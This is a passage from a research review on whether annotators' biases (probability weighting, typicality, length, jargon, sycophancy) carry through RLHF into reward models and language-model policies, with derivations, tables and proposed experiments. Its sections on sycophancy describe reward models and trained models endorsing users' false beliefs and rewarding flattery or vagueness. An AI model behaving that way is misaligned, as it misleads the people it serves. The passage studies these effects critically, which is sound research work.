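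Oprea has replied that the correlation between errors in lotteries and errors in mirrors is about as strong among participants who made no mistakes in training. If so, confusion about the instructions cannot explain all of his result. The correlation still does not show how much of the weighting is a mistake, because it would also arise if the distortion were mostly about risk and difficulty added a little to it. Random answers are also a poor explanation for the 1992 results, because the estimates there are medians, which a minority of random answers would barely move. According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated the fourfold pattern. These replications do not show what causes the pattern, since each of the rival accounts predicts it for ordinary gambles.

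The accounts differ about text. If weighting is a response to stated odds, it should not occur when a user reads answers without any. If it adapts to recent experience, users have a curve, but it depends on which outputs they have seen lately and changes as they get used to a new model. A curve measured on gambles would then be little guide to theirs. On Oprea's account, the distortion should appear wherever people have to combine many pieces into one value. Judging a model's overall usefulness from a hundred past answers is such a task, but reading a single short answer probably is not. Oprea expects the same errors in a far broader range of settings than gambling, so his account gives some support to extending the curve to text.

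Oprea's account also weakens the case for imitating the distortion. A person who overvalues a riskless set of boxes because adding up their contents is difficult would be better off knowing the correct sum, and he argues that economists should not accommodate such errors when they measure welfare. If the weighting is a mistake, training a model to match it moves the model toward users' misjudgments rather than what benefits them.

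### From dollars to text

Liu and colleagues apply the monetary curve to text because measuring perceived probabilities over a whole vocabulary is not feasible. They assume only the curve's general shape and do not fix γ at 0.61. Their sampling procedure has adjustable constants, so it can imitate a wide range of distributions.

Even the curve's shape puts great weight on the part researchers know least about. Suppose a model can give 1,000 equally likely answers to a prompt, all of them gains and ranked from worst to best. With γ at 0.61, the best answer gets a weight of 1.4%, which is 14 times its probability of 0.1%. An answer in the middle gets about 0.05%, half its probability. The best 50 answers together get 13% of the weight, and how it is divided among them depends on the curve at probabilities below 5%, where Tversky and Kahneman do not vouch for the fit.

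Liu and colleagues rank outputs by surprisal, the log-ratio of policy to reference probability, but users see neither probability. In an experiment with money, by contrast, everyone can see that \$100 is better than \$50. Any answer that both models give equally often has a surprisal of zero, whether it is excellent or terrible. Surprisal measures how far training has moved the model, and a perceptual curve could distort that movement only if users could sense it.

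The subject of the text may also matter. Tversky and Kahneman report that people prefer a bet in their own field of expertise to a bet on a chance device with the same probability of winning. They conclude that different domains call for different weighting functions, some of which may lie entirely above others. A programmer might treat a 5% chance of a mistake differently in code and in medical advice, a difference that a single weighting function for every prompt would miss.

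Researchers could test the assumption on a small scale by sorting a model's answers to a prompt into three grades of quality and varying the share of excellent ones from 5% to 95%. One group of readers would learn the shares as numbers, and another would read twenty sampled answers one at a time. Each reader would then choose repeatedly between a fresh answer from the model and a fixed answer of known quality. The quality at which a reader switches corresponds to the sure amount in the 1992 experiment, so researchers could estimate a weighting curve for each group. They would compare each reader's choices with the shares that reader had actually seen, to separate distortion from sampling error. If the second group's curve resembled the one for money, that would support the assumption. A straight line, or a curve bent the other way, would mean that the loss function contains a human bias that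 the model's users do not have.

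## Tracing annotators' biases into reward models and policies

Researchers still have to assume how people weight the probabilities of text. But raters' preference for familiar, long or agreeable answers is visible in training data, and researchers can check whether models trained on those raters' choices share it.

The weakest evidence is a correlation in preference data, where raters choose answers with some feature more often than answers without it. Answers with the feature may also be better in other ways, so researchers also build counterfactual pairs, two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. These pairs show whether a person or a reward model responds to the feature itself, but not how the reward model came to do so. To learn that, researchers have to retrain the model on altered labels.

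### A preference for familiar text

A chatbot asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke five times. This loss of variety is called mode collapse, and it often follows feedback training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. They base this hypothesis on psychology findings that people like what they have encountered before and judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

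They write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \tau \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \epsilon(x).$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the answer's true usefulness. The reference model is the pretrained base model, and its log-probability is a proxy for familiarity. The weight $\tau$ measures how much raters reward familiarity for its own sake. The noise term $\epsilon$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared.

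To estimate $\tau$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate human ratings of each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. Within these pairs, the answer to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated $\tau$ at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a margin of 0.07.

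These are real ratings, but two equally correct answers need not be equally good. A clearly written answer may be both more probable and more helpful. Length could also affect the result, because Zhang and colleagues measured log-probability per token, and later tokens in a text are usually easier to predict. Raters who like long answers could therefore appear to like familiar ones. The result supports the label claim only if correctness covers everything that raters ought to value.

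The step from ratings to policy is a short derivation. As in DPO, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty on drift. The familiarity term contributes a factor of $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\tau/\beta}$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\kappa}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad \kappa = 1 + \tau/\beta.$$

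Any positive $\tau$ makes the exponent $\kappa$ larger than 1, which widens the base model's existing probability gaps. If one of two equally good answers was twice as probable as the other, it becomes $2^{\kappa}$ times as probable. The table shows the effect on four equally good jokes when $\tau$ is 0.57.

| Joke | Base model | Trained policy, β = 0.57 (κ = 2) | Trained policy, β = 0.1 (κ = 6.7) |
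|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 13% |
| C | 20% | 13% | 0.8% |
| D | 10% | 3% | under 0.01% |

The chance that two requests produce the same joke rises from 30% to 39% with the stronger penalty and to 77% with the weaker one.

The example applies 0.57 to the log-probability of the whole joke, as the formula requires, but the HelpSteer estimate is per token. For a 20-token joke, a per-token weight of 0.57 equals a whole-joke weight of 0.029. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $\kappa$ is then about 1.3, and joke A rises from 40% to just 44%. The derivation proves the direction of the effect, but the estimate does not show that it is large enough to explain the collapse users see.

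As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking the model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee with the probability of each. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke gives the most typical one, while a model asked for a distribution gives something close to the varied distribution it learned in pretraining. In creative writing, the prompt made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. It also recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

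This shows that feedback training hides much of the variety without erasing it. It is weak evidence about the cause, because the prompt could work equally well if something other than raters' taste had produced the collapse. The claim that models inherit typicality bias from raters therefore rests on a correlation in the ratings and a derivation, not on an experiment that changes the labels.

### Other explanations for lost diversity

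A policy can collapse even if raters have no typicality bias. Suppose they find joke A slightly better, by 0.2 units of reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of joke A by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and its share rises from 40% to 83%. A small, genuine preference and a weak penalty thus produce nearly the same collapse as in the last column of the table.

Lost diversity can also come from training on too few examples. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two independent answers to a prompt coincide and divided this by the rate in human data. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on survey questions. On programming problems, where they measured how similar two solutions were,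 the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers moved the ratios toward 1, whether they started above or below it.

That result concerns supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples and uses no preference labels. Skobelev and colleagues accept that typicality bias would persist however much preference data developers collected, since more data would only give a more precise estimate of a biased preference. Both accounts can be true, and varying the amount of data can distinguish them, because more data should reduce a loss of diversity caused by sampling error but not one caused by raters' taste.

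The timing of the diversity loss is harder to reconcile with raters as the sole cause. Skobelev and colleagues cite a comparison by Karouzos and colleagues (2026) in which some model families lost most of their diversity during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. Preference labels cannot explain the loss during supervised fine-tuning, because training had not yet used them.

A model's habits can sometimes be traced to a particular set of training texts. Many models keep naming fictional characters Elara or Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced a recurring pattern of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. In the paper's own experiments with 20 models, a procedure built on verbalized sampling reduced repeated names by 89% on average.

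### Changing one feature at a time

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) went beyond correlation in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by testing five features separately: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Sycophancy here means validating the user, as in "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Vagueness means making many general claims instead of a few specific ones.

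For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it had the feature, then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. Four reward models scored every pair. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The judges were recruited from an online platform, except for vagueness, which three of the researchers judged because the questions needed expertise.

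The reward models preferred the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. People and reward models agreed most on lists, which both chose in about nine cases out of ten. Across all five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual answers. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Yet the two disagreed in 40.6% of these pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the models had chosen at random.

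Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for reward models, so on average people slightly disliked the features that the models rewarded. The researchers describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the models' preferences, which is true of the size of the correlations but ignores their opposite signs.

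Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the origin of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the training data shared by all four reward models. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one used jargon. Answers with jargon were therefore chosen more often in the training data, although the people in the experiment mostly rejected jargon when it was the only difference. The two groups of raters may have had different tastes, or jargon in natural answers may come with real expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that a feature is more noticeable when it varies alone.

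A reward model can rely on a feature more than people do even if no rater is biased. Suppose raters care only about completeness, and the more complete answer is also the longer one in 80% of the training pairs. Length is easier to detect than completeness, so the reward model learns to reward length. Given two equally complete answers, the raters would be indifferent, but the model would pick the longer. Its preference comes from the labels, and altering the labels would change it, yet the label claim is false because the raters judged correctly. **Retraining can show that a preference came from the labels, but it takes a counterfactual test on people to show that it was ever a human bias.**

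Bharadwaj and colleagues did retrain the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and fine-tuned the models on the edited pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | Change in how often the models prefer it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
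| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The clear improvements are on vagueness and jargon. For lists and sycophancy, the models had no excess preference to correct. Pushing them further may have made them agree with people slightly less, though the intervals include no change. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, stayed about the same.

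The experiment is better evidence that a preference for jargon can be reduced than that it came from the original labels. Enough new examples against jargon would reduce the preference whatever its source. To test whether the labels caused it, researchers would have to remove the imbalance from them, then train a new reward model and policy from scratch.

### When optimization amplifies sycophancy

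Researchers have studied the step from reward model to policy in more detail for sycophancy, which here means endorsing a user's false belief rather than flattery in general. The main early evidence is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues (2023). According to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026), they found the behaviour in five leading AI assistants across varied writing tasks. In existing human preference data, they also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This analysis used real human judgements, but it shows only a correlation.

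Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and let $p$ be the share of the base model's answers that agree with it. In the notation used above, the best policy agrees more often than the base model by

$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0},$$

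where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing answers and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ exceeds $m_0$. If 30% of the base model's answers agree and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 higher than every correction, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the share rises to 54%. A base model that almost never agrees with the false belief has a $p$ near zero, so a small reward gap hardly changes it.

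With a strong penalty on drift, the condition reduces to a comparison of average rewards. With a weak penalty, a few very high scores can decide the outcome. Suppose all corrections score 0, while nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1 and the tenth scores 0.5. The agreeing answers score lower on average, and with $\beta$ at 1 their share falls slightly, from 30% to 29.6%. With the same raters and reward model but $\beta$ at 0.1, their share rises to 87%, because training concentrates on the rare high-scoring answers.

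Shapira and colleagues then link the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create the gap. For each such pair, they take the log of the odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the average reward gap is positive exactly when the average log-odds is positive.

A simple majority for agreement is not enough. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds are slightly negative, because one near-unanimous rejection outweighs nine mild preferences.

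Real raters may not follow the Bradley–Terry model. For that case, Shapira and colleagues prove a weaker result, which requires the bias to exceed a threshold that grows with the reward model's average error. If all choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's estimates are off by two percentage points on average, it is enough for the average log-odds of choosing agreement to exceed 0.22, which is equivalent to choosing it about 55.5% of the time. Both results assume unlimited preference data.

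Their experiments tested public reward models and recruited no annotators. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, so they favoured the correcting answers on most.

They next had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Generating more candidates increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The derivation predicts this direction when the average gap reflects the high end of the scores, so the new finding is that a gap measured on one model's deliberately written answers also holds for another model's ordinary ones. This supports the link from reward to behaviour,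 but the link from raters to reward still rests on the theorem and on the correlation that Sharma and colleagues found.

One of the paper's conjectures suggests a way to test that link with real people. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, labels should be more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Researchers could randomly assign prompts to their own writers or to other raters, train a reward model on each set of labels, and compare the gaps.

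### Tired raters and discounted choices

A bias may also depend on raters' working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. They offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no annotator data or simulation showing that the shift occurs.

They argue that such a shift remains when developers pool many labels. Suppose rested raters choose the more emotionally validating of two answers 50% of the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If 40% of all judgements come from strained raters, the pooled share is 58%, and collecting a million more labels under the same conditions will not change it. Random errors in both directions would cancel out. Checks that look for disagreement between raters may miss the problem, because raters under the same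 strain shift in the same direction.

Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 judgements of the same comparison have a correlation of 0.01 with one another, their average is only about as precise as the average of 91 independent judgements.

Annotators' biases are hard to trace because preference datasets seldom record workload, breaks or what raters saw earlier. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore include a pilot study of public models' outputs. An unusual amount of emotional validation in those outputs could have many causes, and they make no claim about how any particular model was trained. Datasets often do include timestamps, which would allow a more direct test. A company that assigned pairs to raters in random order could compare choices made early and late in a shift.

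In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) assume that some labels are biased and try to limit the damage. They also provide the most direct evidence that a policy can acquire a bias from its labels, although they simulated the bias and used no annotators. Their main dataset consists of test questions on 29 cognitive biases, and each question has one sound answer and one biased answer. They set how often the labels favoured the biased answer, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train a policy with GRPO.

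| Labels favouring the biased answer | Sound answers, ordinary training | Sound answers, discounted labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 75% | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 83% | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time, so part of its bias predates the feedback. Raising the share of biased labels from half to three quarters almost eliminated sound answers. The training settings were otherwise the same, so the labels caused the difference.

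The policy also became far more biased than its labels, a quarter of which still favoured the sound answer. The formula from Shapira and colleagues shows how this can happen. Labels split three to one imply a reward gap of 1.1, and with $\beta$ at 0.3 that gap is enough to lower a model's share of sound answers from 42.4% to about 2%.

Horter and colleagues discount suspect labels by having a language model estimate the probability $D$ that bias influenced a choice. They convert this into a weight $w = \sigma(k(\theta - D))$, where $\theta$ sets the level of suspicion at which discounting begins and $k$ sets how abruptly it takes effect. The weight multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. If a question has three biased labels with a weight of 0.2 each and one sound label with a weight of 0.8, the biased labels have a combined weight of only 0.6, so the sound label outweighs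 them.

The results depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognized more than 85% of the time, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. The policy mostly learned to avoid the biases the judge could already recognize, so the method is close to replacing some of the human labels with the judge's own.

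The simulation also makes the judge's task easier than it would be with real raters, because every question has one answer known to be better. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overriding people's choices risks paternalism. When someone prefers the more familiar of two jokes, a judge would have to decide whether to discount the preference as a bias or accept that the person finds that joke funnier.

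## Telling an inherited bias from one already present after pretraining

Part of the bias in Horter and colleagues' model was present before it was trained on any labels, and the same may be true of any model that has picked up human habits of judgement from its pretraining text. Because of this pretraining confound, finding a bias in a finished model doesn't show that feedback introduced it.

One check is to test a model before and after the later stages of training, and the results depend on the bias. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares the base version of a Qwen model with its instruction-tuned version, which was trained further on example instructions and answers. Both judged 327 research proposals that experts had already assessed. The base model recognized 19.0% of the unsound proposals and the tuned model 19.2%, while both accepted over 92% of the sound ones. Tuning is therefore unlikely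 to be the main cause of the models' leniency toward unsound proposals. Prompting had a far larger effect than tuning. With a more aggressive prompt, the base model recognized 98.7% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 3.4% of the sound ones.

Other biases appear in a model's answers only after tuning. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) covers seven biases triggered by a cue in the prompt, such as a user's suggested answer. Pretrained models almost never switched their answers to follow the cue. Their activations contained only a weak trace of the bias, which alignment tuning made three to five times stronger. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews earlier work with mixed results, in which tuning weakened some human-like biases and introduced others.

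A before-and-after test can mislead when the base model is too poor at answering questions to show a bias. For example, the base version of T5, an open model from Google, scores 23.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing gives 25%. A model that answers at random gives the same average answer with and without an anchor, so its anchoring score is zero whatever it picked up in pretraining.

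The base model may also have learned from models already trained with feedback. Qwen's developers used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter the pretraining data for Qwen2.5 and to write some of it. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* suggests this may be why Qwen's base models behaved unusually. If the developers did the same for the later Qwen model in *SoundnessBench*, that may be part of why that model's two versions agree.

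### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak and colleagues compare only instruction-tuned models, so they don't have to rely on base models' answers. They started with two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the public datasets developers had used to tune them. OLMo was tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between a user and an assistant. T5 was tuned on Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

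They chose T5 and OLMo because tuning had moved some biases in opposite directions in the two models. One was belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether it follows. On valid arguments, tuning raised T5's score from −0.03 to 0.50 and lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. Either the base model or the dataset could explain the contrast, since the tuned models differ in both.

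Cross-tuning separates the two sources of bias by also training each base model on the other's instruction dataset. Itzhak and colleagues trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which changed the order of the examples and the starting values of the added parameters. They tested the twelve models on 32 biases, most with 1,000 test cases each. If biases come from the instruction data, the models trained on Flan should show similar biases regardless of their base. If they come from pretraining, the models built on OLMo should show similar biases regardless of their dataset. A mixed pattern would mean that both matter, or that any effect is too small to detect.

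The scores for individual biases, averaged over the seeds, include examples of both patterns:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias and the framing effect, such as preferring a "90% survival rate" to a "10% mortality rate", depend almost entirely on the base model here. Loss aversion and negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, vary with the dataset. The last row may be mostly chance, because OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 across the three seeds.

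To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points grouped by base model or by dataset. Their main measure, the silhouette score, compares a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no grouping. The score was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by dataset and 0.014 for random grouping. An algorithm that formed its own two groups also scored 0.104.

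Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their comparison supports this, but the 0.104 for grouping by base model is close to zero, so even the better grouping is loose. On the averaged scores, the base model makes the larger difference for 18 of the 32 biases and the dataset for 13, though many of these differences are small. When they used scores for individual scenarios instead of one average per bias, grouping by dataset was also better than chance (0.034, against 0.066 for grouping by base model).

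To save computing power, they had trained only a limited set of added parameters, which might keep a tuned model unusually close to its base. They therefore repeated the analysis on six fully tuned models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping the models by base model again worked better, scoring 0.096 against 0.014.

"Pretraining" in this design covers everything that differs between two base models. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, and the design can't separate the effects of these differences. The analysis also detects only differences between models. A human bias found in all large collections of text, or a bias that any instruction tuning produces, would raise the scores of all twelve models and leave the grouping unchanged.

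The experiment also does not show that the biases were present before tuning. Belief bias was close to zero in both base models and appeared only after tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a latent bias that tuning brings out, but they did not measure it. The two base models might instead respond differently to the same tuning.

The experiment's most important limitation for the inheritance claim is that it used no preference labels or reward model. It compared two ordinary instruction datasets, neither designed to be biased. Heavily biased labels can have a much larger effect, as they did in the simulation by Horter and colleagues.

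### Reward models built on different base models

A reward model is usually a language model trained further to output a score, so its scores can reflect preferences it had before that training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten leading public reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The words came from a psychological dictionary of terms for agency, meaning individual goals (freedom, success), and communion, meaning relationships (love, family).

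The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

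Liu and colleagues used scores from ArmoRM, one of the Llama-based models, in their instruction-following experiments. Some of the preferences reflected in those scores may therefore come from Llama rather than from human raters.

The same split exists in the probabilities that small Llama and Gemma models assign to the words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned models over their whole shared vocabulary. As in DPO, they treated the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward. A plain log-ratio gives extreme values to junk. A token with probability one in a billion under Gemma and one in a million under Llama gets 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. They therefore weighted the log-ratio by the token's average probability,

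$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the probability under Gemma and $q$ the probability under Llama. The junk token now scores 0.000003, while a word that goes from 10% to 40% scores 0.35. Out of 85,517 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model.

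These comparisons do not rule out differences in how developers trained the ten reward models. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own from a Llama model and a Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped shrinking.

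They then varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 preferences. More data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took around 100,000 preferences. Another group's reward models, trained on more than 630,000 preferences, still showed a striking gap. That group's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write, which may preserve its biases as well. In a smaller test, a reward model built on Qwen preferred communion even more strongly than the one built on Gemma, and training on 100,000 preferences did not close its gap with either of the others.

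Identical labels thus produced different reward models, so the labels were not the only source of the models' preferences. The narrowing gap shows that the labels did have an influence. Preferring love to freedom is not a perception bias, because no standard makes either answer correct. One-word answers also cannot show whether a preference for long or familiar answers persists in the same way.

### Human-like perception without preference training

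Image generators provide a more direct test of perception. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) studies the Thatcher illusion. A face with its eyes and mouth turned upside down looks grotesque, but much less so when the whole picture is inverted. The alteration is the same either way, so missing it in the inverted picture is a perception bias when judged against what was changed in the image.

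Fukiage made 280 pairs of original and altered pictures from 140 faces, upright and inverted. Another 288 pairs showed computer-generated scenes with swapped shadows, swapped reflections or inconsistent lighting. Nearly 250 people rated how natural the pictures looked, without seeing an original and its altered version side by side.

For the 25 image and video generators, Fukiage used each model's training loss. These models learn to reconstruct pictures from noisy versions, and the loss measures their prediction error. A higher loss suggests that a picture is less typical of what the model has learned, although the amount of detail in the picture also affects the loss. Losses for single pictures hardly tracked the human ratings, so Fukiage subtracted the loss for the original from the loss for the altered version. This removes most of the effect of what the two pictures share.

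These differences correlated with the drop in human naturalness ratings at a median of 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for the scenes, and the highest correlations were 0.84 and 0.64. Part of the agreement on faces comes from the large difference between upright and inverted pictures. When Fukiage removed the average difference between conditions, the median for faces fell to 0.41, but the correlation stayed positive for every model.

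The pattern does not require preference training. Stable Diffusion v1.5, whose published training recipe includes none, reached 0.83 on faces. A model trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, reached 0.58. A likely reason is that upright faces are far more common than inverted ones, both in photographs and in what people see. Models could then develop the same weakness as people from similar experience, without inheriting it from them.

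Human taste may still have played a part, because people chose which photographs to take, publish and include in the training data. Fukiage acknowledges that the study cannot separate the effects of these choices from those of general visual statistics. The resemblance is also incomplete. People reacted strongly to a reflection of slightly the wrong colour, but the models' losses changed little. On reflections in general, larger models were more sensitive to errors but no closer to the human ratings.

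Fukiage's result is encouraging but indirect evidence for Liu and colleagues. It links human perception to the probability a model assigns, but it compares two pictures under one model, whereas surprisal as Liu and colleagues define it compares one output under two models. Nobody in Fukiage's experiment judged that second kind of comparison.

### Models that choose between gambles

In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) also fitted prospect theory to language models' own choices. They gave seven models 35 pairs of gambles from an established experiment with human participants and sampled each choice 256 times. They told the models not to calculate expected values, and told the open models not to reason at all, so the answers may differ from the models' default choices.

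The table shows the fitted loss aversion λ, the fitted weighting constant γ, and the weight that γ implies for a 10% chance. Wang and colleagues counted a fit as reliable if its predicted choice rates were off by at most 20 percentage points on average and the formula explained the choices sufficiently better than random guessing.

| Model | λ | γ | Weight of a 10% chance | Reliable fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
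| Human participants, earlier study | 2.63 | 0.69 | 17% | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.75 | 16% | no |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.58 | 19% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.03% | yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 0.90 | 12% | no |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.87 | 13% | yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.1% | yes |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.81 | 14% | yes |

Even the five reliable fits do not share a human pattern. Three of these models overweight small probabilities, and two treat a 10% chance as almost nothing. Fitted loss aversion ranges from 0.01, where losses barely count, to 4.00. Both values look like limits of the fitting procedure rather than real estimates. Only seven of the 35 pairs involve losses.

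Wang and colleagues next replaced the numbers with words. To measure how a model interpreted a phrase such as "highly likely", they had it choose between a chance of winning \$100 described by that phrase and a numerical chance of winning the same prize, and looked for the number at which it chose each option half the time. They then put pairs of phrases into the original gambles and refitted the parameters.

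When both options used words, Mistral's γ rose from 0.58 to 1.33, which reduced the weight on a 10% chance from 19% to 5%. Qwen2.5-32B's γ fell from 0.87 to 0.66, while its λ rose from 1.21 to 1.82. Wang and colleagues conclude that gambles with equivalent odds can lead to different choices, and that the fitted values are not stable measures of a model's attitude to risk.

The verbal odds did not always match the numerical odds they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, "somewhat likely" replaced 10% and "almost certain" replaced 90%, but the model interpreted these phrases as 46% and 97.5%, which become 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%. The new fit used the rescaled values, but this corrects for the mismatch only if prospect theory describes the model well. Some of the shift may therefore reflect different gambles rather than different wording.

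**How a model chooses between gambles is a different question from whether its loss function encodes a human bias.** In these experiments, γ describes how a finished model responds to odds written in a prompt. In *Humanline*, γ describes how people are assumed to perceive the probabilities of a model's outputs, and training uses that assumed perception to decide which tokens to learn from. A model can learn human-like choices between gambles from text written by people even if its loss function encodes no human bias, and a model that learned mathematics with a loss that does encode one could still choose the gamble with the highest expected value every time.

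## From human perception to a loss function: the argument step by step

Liu and colleagues start from the curve fitted to gambles, without measuring γ for readers of text, and reach a training method through a series of assumptions, proofs and illustrations. The earliest of these come from the 2024 work on KTO.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| What a person gains or loses from an output is its surprisal | Assumed |
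| DPO and PPO contain a value function applied to surprisal | Proved, for a broad definition |
| People distort the probabilities of outputs as they distort the odds of gambles | Assumed |
| Training samples drawn almost as people perceive them give almost the right utility | Proved (Proposition 3.4) |
| Online samples are closer to perception than offline samples | Illustrated |
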